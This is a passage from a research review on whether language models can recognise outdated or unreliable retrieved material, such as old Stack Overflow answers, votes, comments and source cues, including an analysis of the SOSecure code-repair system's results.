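Suppose a model gives the old answer to 45 of the 50 questions while the advice is valid and to 38 after it stops applying. The gap is 0.90 − 0.76 = 0.14. A perfect model would have a gap of 1, and a model that always followed or always ignored the document would have a gap of 0.

In two other versions of the test, the prompt also stated the validity boundary. One version gave it in a sentence and the other in a small table.

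| Applicability gap | Dates only | Boundary in a sentence | Boundary in a table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With dates alone, the two large models switched from the old answer to the new one in only 6 or 7 of the 50 cases. With an explicit boundary, they switched in 47 to 50. The small models improved much less.

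An explicit boundary makes the task far easier because the model only has to check which of two dates comes first, which requires no knowledge of PyTorch. Ahmed and colleagues analyzed the large models' internal workings and found that some of the components that helped turn the date into an answer also helped compare ordinary numbers, which fits this explanation.

A model given only dates must have learned when the advice changed. The low scores could mean that the models had not learned this, or that they had but failed to use it. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking each model when each change happened, then testing it only on the changes it dated correctly.

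It is unclear how far these results apply to Stack Overflow, because none of the documents was a Stack Overflow thread. Each was a single constructed sentence, whereas a real answer has code, explanations and sometimes a version number, all of which could help a model judge its age. Apart from GPT-5.5's 18 questions, the software results come from four open models released in 2024, and the test with changed dates used only those four.

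### Re-ranking by date

If models cannot reliably discount outdated documents, a search system could try to filter out those documents. Ordinary retrieval does not do this, because it "matches meaning rather than time", according to *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a test on amended customs rules from Bangladesh.

Ahmed and colleagues tried a re-ranker that adds a document's age to its score:

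score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency

The recency score ranges from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. A document gets an extra 0.1 if its wording indicates that one piece of advice has replaced another.

Suppose a collection runs from 2016 to 2026. A 2020 document on `torch.lstsq` has a similarity of 0.80 and a recency of 0.4, so it scores 0.60. A 2022 document on the replacement has a similarity of 0.70 and a recency of 0.6, so it scores 0.65 and comes first. If the two dates were swapped, the outdated document would come first, with a score of 0.70 to the other's 0.55.

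The researchers tested the re-ranker on collections with one current and two outdated documents per question. They measured its effect on answers from Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine, but not in software. With accurate dates, the error rate fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, but 53% to 61% of the answers were still wrong. Without dates, the results ranged from 4 points better to 1 point worse. With incorrect dates, the re-ranker never chose the current document, which was worse than ignoring dates.

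Favouring recent documents can also worsen rankings when the facts have not changed. An and colleagues tested an existing method, TempRALM, that adds a score for time to the score for relevance. On changing facts, it raised the ranking score from 62 to 78 out of 100. On stable facts, where the researchers had assigned the dates at random, the score fell from 61 to 40. The sorting answer from 2016 could be ranked too low for the same reason. An instruction that An and colleagues refined by repeated testing did better than TempRALM, scoring 79 on changing facts and 59 on stable ones.

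Another common approach uses a half-life. The default formula in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) is:

score = 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × (1/2)^(age in days ÷ 14)

After six months, the second part is worth about 0.00004, so the formula would do almost nothing to separate most Stack Overflow answers by age. An answer from 2012 and one from last spring would get almost the same score if they matched the question equally well. A half-life of a year, as in the site's Trending sort, would separate recent answers better. But it would penalise the sorting answer as heavily as a LangChain answer of the same age, because the formula doesn't account for how fast each subject changes.

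Other systems have similar trouble. *Re3* (2025) describes a retriever that handles relevance and recency separately. It ranked the right document first in 92% of tests that required matching the time a question was about, but in only 65% of those that required avoiding outdated documents. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) reports that sorting everything by recency can make results less relevant, and that a model instructed to favour recent statements can still choose the wrong one.

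### What a Stack Overflow answer's dates reveal

Software that requests an answer from Stack Overflow can get the dates on which the answer was posted, last edited and last active, as the example in Stack Overflow's *Type answer* shows. A web page may also come with the date on which a search tool collected it. According to Oh and colleagues, the web-crawling services Diffbot and Firecrawl both supply this kind of date.

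An answer's posting date shows when its first version was written, but many answers were probably already obsolete when posted. Mukherjee and Hellendoorn found that the year of posting "only poorly explained" which answers were outdated. The posting date can also make a thoroughly updated answer look older than it is.

The date of the last edit can make old code look recent, because correcting a spelling mistake in an answer from 2011 gives it a new date without changing the code. The last-activity date is even vaguer. StORMeD, a research version of the site's data, defines it only as the last date on which the answer "had an activity".

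The most useful single date to give a model would probably be that of the last substantial change to the code. The site does not list this date separately, but a developer could work it out from the edit history. Even this date would show only when someone last worked on the code, not whether the advice still held.

To determine whether an answer still applies, a model needs the software versions the answer covers and the version the user has. A coding agent can often find the user's version in the project's files. The versions the answer covers are harder to find, because the question's tags only sometimes include one and answers have no field for a version range.

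Zhang and colleagues suggested labelling obsolete answers with the versions they are valid for. In 2021, Stack Exchange proposed version labels for answers, which would have made explicit which versions an answer applied to. The idea was at an early stage, and a user quoted in Stack Exchange's *Timeline for Version labels for answers* pointed out that one label could cover a range of versions. The site had also begun to mark some answers as outdated, but Mukherjee and Hellendoorn found only nine with that mark.

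Without such labels, a model has to judge from the text. Mukherjee and Hellendoorn tested this on 942 examples from real answers and comments, which people had labelled as obsolete or not. GPT-3.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 72% and GPT-4 reached 59%, where guessing would give 50%. A much smaller model the researchers trained for the task reached 92%. The examples included no dates. Text that only pointed out obsolete code also counted as obsolete, so the test partly measured whether models could recognise a complaint. Both GPT models are now several generations old. A better test would have current models judge whether the advice in real answers still applies, given the answers' dates and the user's software version.

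## Whether models can use votes, acceptance marks and comments

Besides its dates, a Stack Overflow answer has a score, often some comments and sometimes an acceptance mark. In the audits, neither the score nor the acceptance mark was a good indicator of whether the code was secure. Comments can be more useful, because a commenter can explain what is wrong with the code and how to fix it.

### Preferences learned without seeing votes

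Models pick up some of voters' preferences even when nobody shows them a vote count. Gritta, Lampouras and Iacobacci (2024), in *HumanRankEval*, tested whether the answers a model considers most probable are also the ones with the most votes. They collected 7,000 questions from Stack Overflow and other Stack Exchange sites, 500 on each of 14 topics. Four of the topics were Python, Java, C++ and HTML. Each question came with its four highest-scoring answers, and the researchers calculated a number for each answer:

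likelihood = sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens ÷ number of characters

They then calculated the correlation between the four likelihoods and the four vote counts for each question, and averaged it over all the questions. Suppose four answers have 400, 200, 100 and 50 votes, and a model gives them likelihoods of −0.50, −0.55, −0.52 and −0.60. The correlation is 0.74, although the model ranks the third answer above the second.

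Larger models scored higher than smaller ones in the two families that the researchers compared by size. Training a model to follow instructions usually raised its score too. The paper's most prominent figure, 0.96, measures how closely the benchmark's ranking of models matches the ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' replies. It does not measure how closely a model's likelihoods match the votes on answers.

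A high score may partly reflect copying. Popular answers probably appear on more websites and in more programs, so a model may have read them more often during training. Gritta and colleagues think such contamination was low, because otherwise some models would have had inflated scores and the rankings would have agreed less. But they acknowledge that this argument fails if contamination affected all the models about equally, which seems possible for popular answers.

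The benchmark also measures human preference as a single quantity, so it cannot separate safety or timeliness from helpfulness. A model could score well while assigning a higher probability to a popular answer that uses `shell=True` than to a safe one with fewer votes.

### Experiments that show the votes

No published experiment seems to have shown a model the same programming answer with different scores, or with and without an acceptance mark. The nearest evidence comes from *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026), a study of Reddit Answers, a search tool that uses AI to summarise Reddit discussions. The researchers asked it 10,000 questions on subjects such as money, health and technical support, three times each, and collected the discussions it retrieved, which contained 14.68 million comments.

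Within a discussion, the tool strongly favoured comments that were already prominent. Goyal and colleagues observed its choices without altering any scores, so the scores may not have caused this preference. Prominent comments may also be more relevant or better written, and the tool's software may select them before a language model reads anything.

A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could give a model two answers to the question about `ping`, one safe and one with `shell=True`, then swap their scores and see how often the model's choice changed. They could do the same with the acceptance mark.

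A model that relied on these signals could easily count the same opinion twice. *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016), a study of voting across Stack Exchange, found that voters were more likely to choose an answer after the asker had accepted it than before. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) found that an answer's position on the page usually seemed to affect its popularity more than its quality did. Acceptance, a high score and a place near the top are therefore not necessarily three independent judgments of an answer. Readers face the same problem. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) cites earlier research in which acceptance marks and scores misled people into taking insecure advice.

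### Reliable and unreliable sources

There is more evidence on whether models consider a document's source. For *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) had GPT-4o write documents in the style of seven sources, including Encyclopaedia Britannica, Reddit and a fan fiction site. The documents described invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, so no model could already know the facts. Each had a web address that matched its style. The prompts told the models to disregard untrustworthy sources.

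In the first task, only one unreliable document contained an answer, and the model was supposed to say that it did not know. In the second, a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. In the third, the two documents contained different facts, and the model had to write a summary without using the unreliable one.

| Error rate | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
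| Fan fiction was the only source | 99.8% | 71.3% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| Britannica contradicted fan fiction | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Britannica contradicted Reddit | 27.7% | 8.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Summary drew on both Britannica and fan fiction | 29.5% | 6.7% | 33.5% | 48.7% |

The reasoning models (every model in this table except GPT-4o) were good at choosing the better of two conflicting sources. When no better source was available, o3 repeated the fan fiction almost every time. A coding assistant that retrieves a single flawed answer is in a similar position, although it may have learned in training how to write the code safely.

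Models could judge the sources correctly and still fail to act on it. In a second version of the conflict test, Ahdritz and Kleiman used 413 pairs of real news articles and inserted a contradictory detail into each pair. Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered that it did not know. When the researchers asked why, it typically said that the Reuters article was more trustworthy, even though it had not given that article's answer.

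All these models date from 2025 or earlier. The test also depends on differences between websites, but all Stack Overflow answers are on the same website. To tell a good answer from a bad one there, a model has to use the author, the votes, the comments or the code itself.

In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested how the apparent reliability of a passage affects a model's answers. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science questions with passages that cited either an authoritative source or an anonymous online post, and either recent or older findings. The models expressed significantly higher confidence in words when the evidence was stronger. Recent findings also improved accuracy, but authoritative sources sometimes lowered it. Because all these passages contained the correct answer, the experiment shows that models respond to such cues, but not whether they would reject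 a wrong answer from a weak source.

Kim and colleagues also mixed correct and false statements. GPT-4o answered 91.5% of the science questions correctly when given an accurate passage, and 90.5% when the researchers added one false sentence for every two true ones. With only false sentences, its accuracy fell to 67.5%, below the 73% it achieved with no passage. On Stack Overflow, false statements often outnumber true ones.

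*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models on conflicting evidence. When some of the evidence was misinformation, GPT-5 reached the right conclusion in 61.5% of cases, Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 54.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 38.6%. Gemini did far worse than in the SMeL Test's conflict task. One possible reason is that much of the false evidence imitated the style of the true evidence, with scientific citations, so the models could not dismiss it by style. A flawed answer on Stack Overflow can likewise look just like a sound one.

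Yang and colleagues also found that models gave too much weight to whatever came first. In one kind of summary by Llama 3.1 8B, the first document accounted for 69% of the measured influence. If this bias extends to code, models would tend to give too little weight to comments, which normally come after the answer they correct.

### Training with labels of reliability

A model might use such signals better if its training text carried them. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this idea with made-up labels. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases, such as `xyz` for Cleopatra. They then fine-tuned Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages:

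1. The model trained on questions and answers about the aliases, and on separate definitions that said who each alias was. Every definition began with one of two random strings, or tags. Definitions with the first tag matched the answers, and definitions with the second named the wrong person.
2. The model trained on definitions of new aliases, again with the two tags. This time there were no questions, so only the tag suggested whether a definition was reliable.

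The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases. It answered more questions correctly when the definition had carried the reliable tag. The model had learned in the first stage which tag indicated reliability, and in the second it learned more from definitions with that tag. The difference in accuracy was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. It grew with the size of the model and with how consistently the tag indicated reliability.

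When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, a tag it had never seen worked even better than the reliable one. They could not explain this result, which does not fit neatly with the others.

A score or a note about a known flaw could serve as a tag for community answers, but its position may matter. When the tag came at the end of a definition, the effect disappeared in the direct test and weakened in the other test. StarCoder2's developers put the score after each answer, which may be less effective, although the tests used one-line definitions, which are very different from answers with code.

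Using votes as a label has another problem. In the experiment, the reliable tag marked text that helped the model predict other text. An insecure snippet that thousands of programs have copied helps a model predict those programs, so the model could learn to rely on popular answers whether or not they are safe. A label marking answers in which a commenter had reported a vulnerability would be more relevant to security, but nobody seems to have tried it.

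Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest a related method, in which developers add information such as the web address to each document during pretraining. Researchers have trained only small models this way, without the later training that makes a model an assistant, so it is unclear how much the method would help an assistant that is reading search results.

### How SOSecure uses comments

The most direct evidence on comments comes from SOSecure, the system that Mukherjee and Hellendoorn built to revise code a model has already written. It works as follows:

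1. The researchers took the September 2024 data dump and kept Python and C answers that contained code and had at least one comment. They searched the comments for words such as "vulnerable", "CVE" and "deprecated", and kept the answers with a match. This left 43,338 answers for Python and 2,000 for C.
2. When a model has written a program, BM25 compares it with the code in those answers. Mukherjee and Hellendoorn also tried embeddings, but BM25 found more relevant discussions because it matches exact names such as `shell=True`.
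3. The system gives the model its own program and the closest answers with all their comments. The prompt asks it to check for security flaws and fix any it finds.

They tested the system on programs written by language models, using CodeQL, a static analyser, to check for flaws before and after the revision. Two of the three test sets, SALLM and LLMSecEval, consist of programming tasks designed to test security. The third, LMSys, comes from real chatbot conversations. For comparison, the model also revised the same programs without Stack Overflow material, or with only the flaw's CWE number. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

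| Flaws fixed | With Stack Overflow discussions | With the CWE number | With neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SALLM | 38 of 53 (71.7%) | 31 of 53 (58.5%) | 26 of 53 (49.1%) |
| LLMSecEval, Python | 21 of 23 (91.3%) | 16 of 23 (69.6%) | 13 of 23 (56.5%) |
| LMSys | 232 of 240 (96.7%) | 110 of 240 (45.8%) | 90 of 240 (37.5%) |

The discussions helped on all three sets, and CodeQL found no new flaws in the programs revised with them. But two of the sets are small. The result for C, where the model fixed 11 of 15 flaws with the discussions and 8 without them, is even less certain. All the results also come from one small model, GPT-4o mini. A stronger model might find more of the flaws on its own, so the discussions might help it less.

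### One type of fault in the largest set

The most impressive result, on LMSys, depends heavily on a single type of fault. CodeQL had classed 188 of the 240 flaws as CWE-94, or code injection. Separating these from the rest changes the comparison:

| LMSys flaws fixed | With Stack Overflow discussions | With the CWE number | With neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code injection | 188 of 188 | 66 of 188 | 68 of 188 |
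| All other types | 44 of 52 | 44 of 52 | 22 of 52 |

For the other 52 flaws, the discussions still doubled the number of fixes compared with no help, but the CWE number worked equally well. The discussions' large advantage over the CWE number came entirely from code injection flaws.

Many of the 188 cases may involve one setting, `debug=True` in Flask, a tool for building websites in Python. Debug mode helps programmers find errors but can let a visitor run code on the server. Mukherjee and Hellendoorn class the setting as code injection and say that SOSecure corrected it in numerous examples. If it accounts for most of the 188, the result shows mainly that the discussions helped the model change `True` to `False`. This would also explain why the CWE number did not help, since a model told to look for code injection might not think of a debug setting.

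### Fixes that no comment asked for

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the warnings. In one debug-mode case, the retrieved comment praised the debugger as "extremely useful", but the model still turned debug mode off. The comment may have pointed the model to the right line, and the model may already have learned that the setting was unsafe on a public website.

In another case, a program used `pickle`, a Python tool for storing data that can run an attacker's code when it loads a file. The comments warned against a different function, `eval`, which the answer's author had replaced with `pickle`. The model still replaced `pickle` with a safer format, which it had not done without the discussion. It also fixed a flaw in a program that reads XML files, although no comment mentioned that flaw.

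The comparison cannot separate the effect of the comments from that of the answers, because the model received either whole answers with their comments or nothing from Stack Overflow. An answer can contain safer code that the model can copy. Extra text about the same library might also help by prompting the model to use what it learned in training. To isolate the effect of the comments, researchers would need to supply the same answers without them. As another control, they could keep the comments but remove the sentences about security.

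The cases SOSecure failed to fix suggest that specific warnings matter. One program accepted any unknown server when it opened a remote connection. The retrieved discussion did not mention this problem, and the model left it in place, though it did correct a password written into the code. In another case, a comment gave outdated security advice, recommending TLS 1.0, a version of the protocol for encrypted connections that programmers now consider insecure. The revised program still allowed that version, as the original had.

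A program that passes CodeQL may still be unsafe. In the `shell=True` example that introduces SOSecure, a website runs whatever command a visitor sends. The revised program splits the command into a list and doesn't use the shell, so CodeQL no longer flags it. But the visitor still chooses the whole command, so `rm -rf /` would still run. In a similar case, the model produced a much better repair, which allowed only commands from a fixed list. The difference between the two repairs would not show up in the fix rate.

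Most of the test programs also had no tests to check whether they worked. Mukherjee and Hellendoorn inspected revisions by hand and found no sign that the model was simply deleting risky code.

### The 2026 follow-up

*Inference-Time Safety for Code LLMs via Retrieval-Augmented Revision* (Mukherjee and Hellendoorn, 2026) describes SOSecure again and reports the same fix rates, so it is probably a new presentation of the same results rather than a replication. It lists the model as GPT-4, whereas the first paper specifies GPT-4o mini.

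The follow-up paper adds a comparison in which the model revised its LMSys programs without retrieved material. It fixed 41.2% of the flaws, so revision alone does not explain the 96.7% result. However, the two papers contradict each other about the prompt behind the earlier 37.5% result, which came from a comparison without Stack Overflow material. The first paper describes a prompt that asked the model to check for flaws, while the follow-up describes one with no security guidance.

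The follow-up also requires that an answer or one of its comments have at least one upvote. Mukherjee and Hellendoorn say they use this filter only to remove material nobody had endorsed, and that upvotes do not guarantee security. The model then has to evaluate the advice. The fix rates are identical to the earlier ones, so they do not show whether the filter helped.

### Models trained to spot obsolete posts

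SOSecure finds relevant comments with a list of keywords. A trained model could recognise warnings that use none of those keywords, or possibly detect obsolete advice that nobody has commented on. For *Skill over Scale*, Mukherjee and Hellendoorn looked for likely examples of obsolete posts by searching for comments with words such as "deprecated", answers whose code had changed substantially after a comment, and answers that referred to an earlier answer and were posted at least 18 months after the question. Together these searches produced about 493,000 candidates, and people labelled a random 1,000 of them.

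SOBertBase, the small model that reached a balanced accuracy of 92%, has 125 million parameters. GPT-3.5's result rose only to 78% when it was given ten examples and asked to reason. SOBertBase would still wrongly flag many current posts as obsolete. Its precision was 76%, apparently averaged over obsolete and current posts. It missed few obsolete posts, so its precision on current posts must have been close to 100%, which implies that little more than half of the posts it flagged were obsolete.

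Training on votes did not seem to help with this task. StackLlama, a larger model trained on preferences between Stack Exchange answers, reached 72% after fine-tuning for the task, compared with 76% for CodeLlama.

Each example was the text of either an answer or a comment. The researchers used edits to find candidates but did not give the models the earlier and later versions to compare. Recognising text about obsolete code is easier than connecting a comment to the line it criticises. A search tool could still recognise such text and flag possible warnings for a stronger model to check, so false alarms would do less harm.

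### Using a warning and looking for one

SOSecure retrieves only discussions that someone has already linked to security, then asks the model to look for flaws. Under those conditions, the model fixes many more flaws. An ordinary assistant may retrieve a page because it answers the user's question, even though the request doesn't mention security, and the retrieved text might not include the comments. SOSecure's results do not show whether a model would notice a warning in that situation, or open the full page to look for one.

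Other evidence suggests that models often don't check for problems unless prompted. In Sajadi and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 could recognise many flaws but didn't mention them until it was prompted to address vulnerabilities. The SMeL Test shows that prompting is not always enough, since models repeated claims from unreliable sources despite warnings about such sources in the prompts.

Researchers could give models a flawed answer with and without its warning comment, and with and without an instruction to read the comments. If the comment reduced copying only when the instruction was present, models would be able to use warnings but would not be looking for them unless told to. Repeating the test with the comment above the code would show whether models are more likely to miss it in its usual place at the bottom. The test should include current coding agents, which could also be allowed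 to fetch the comments themselves.
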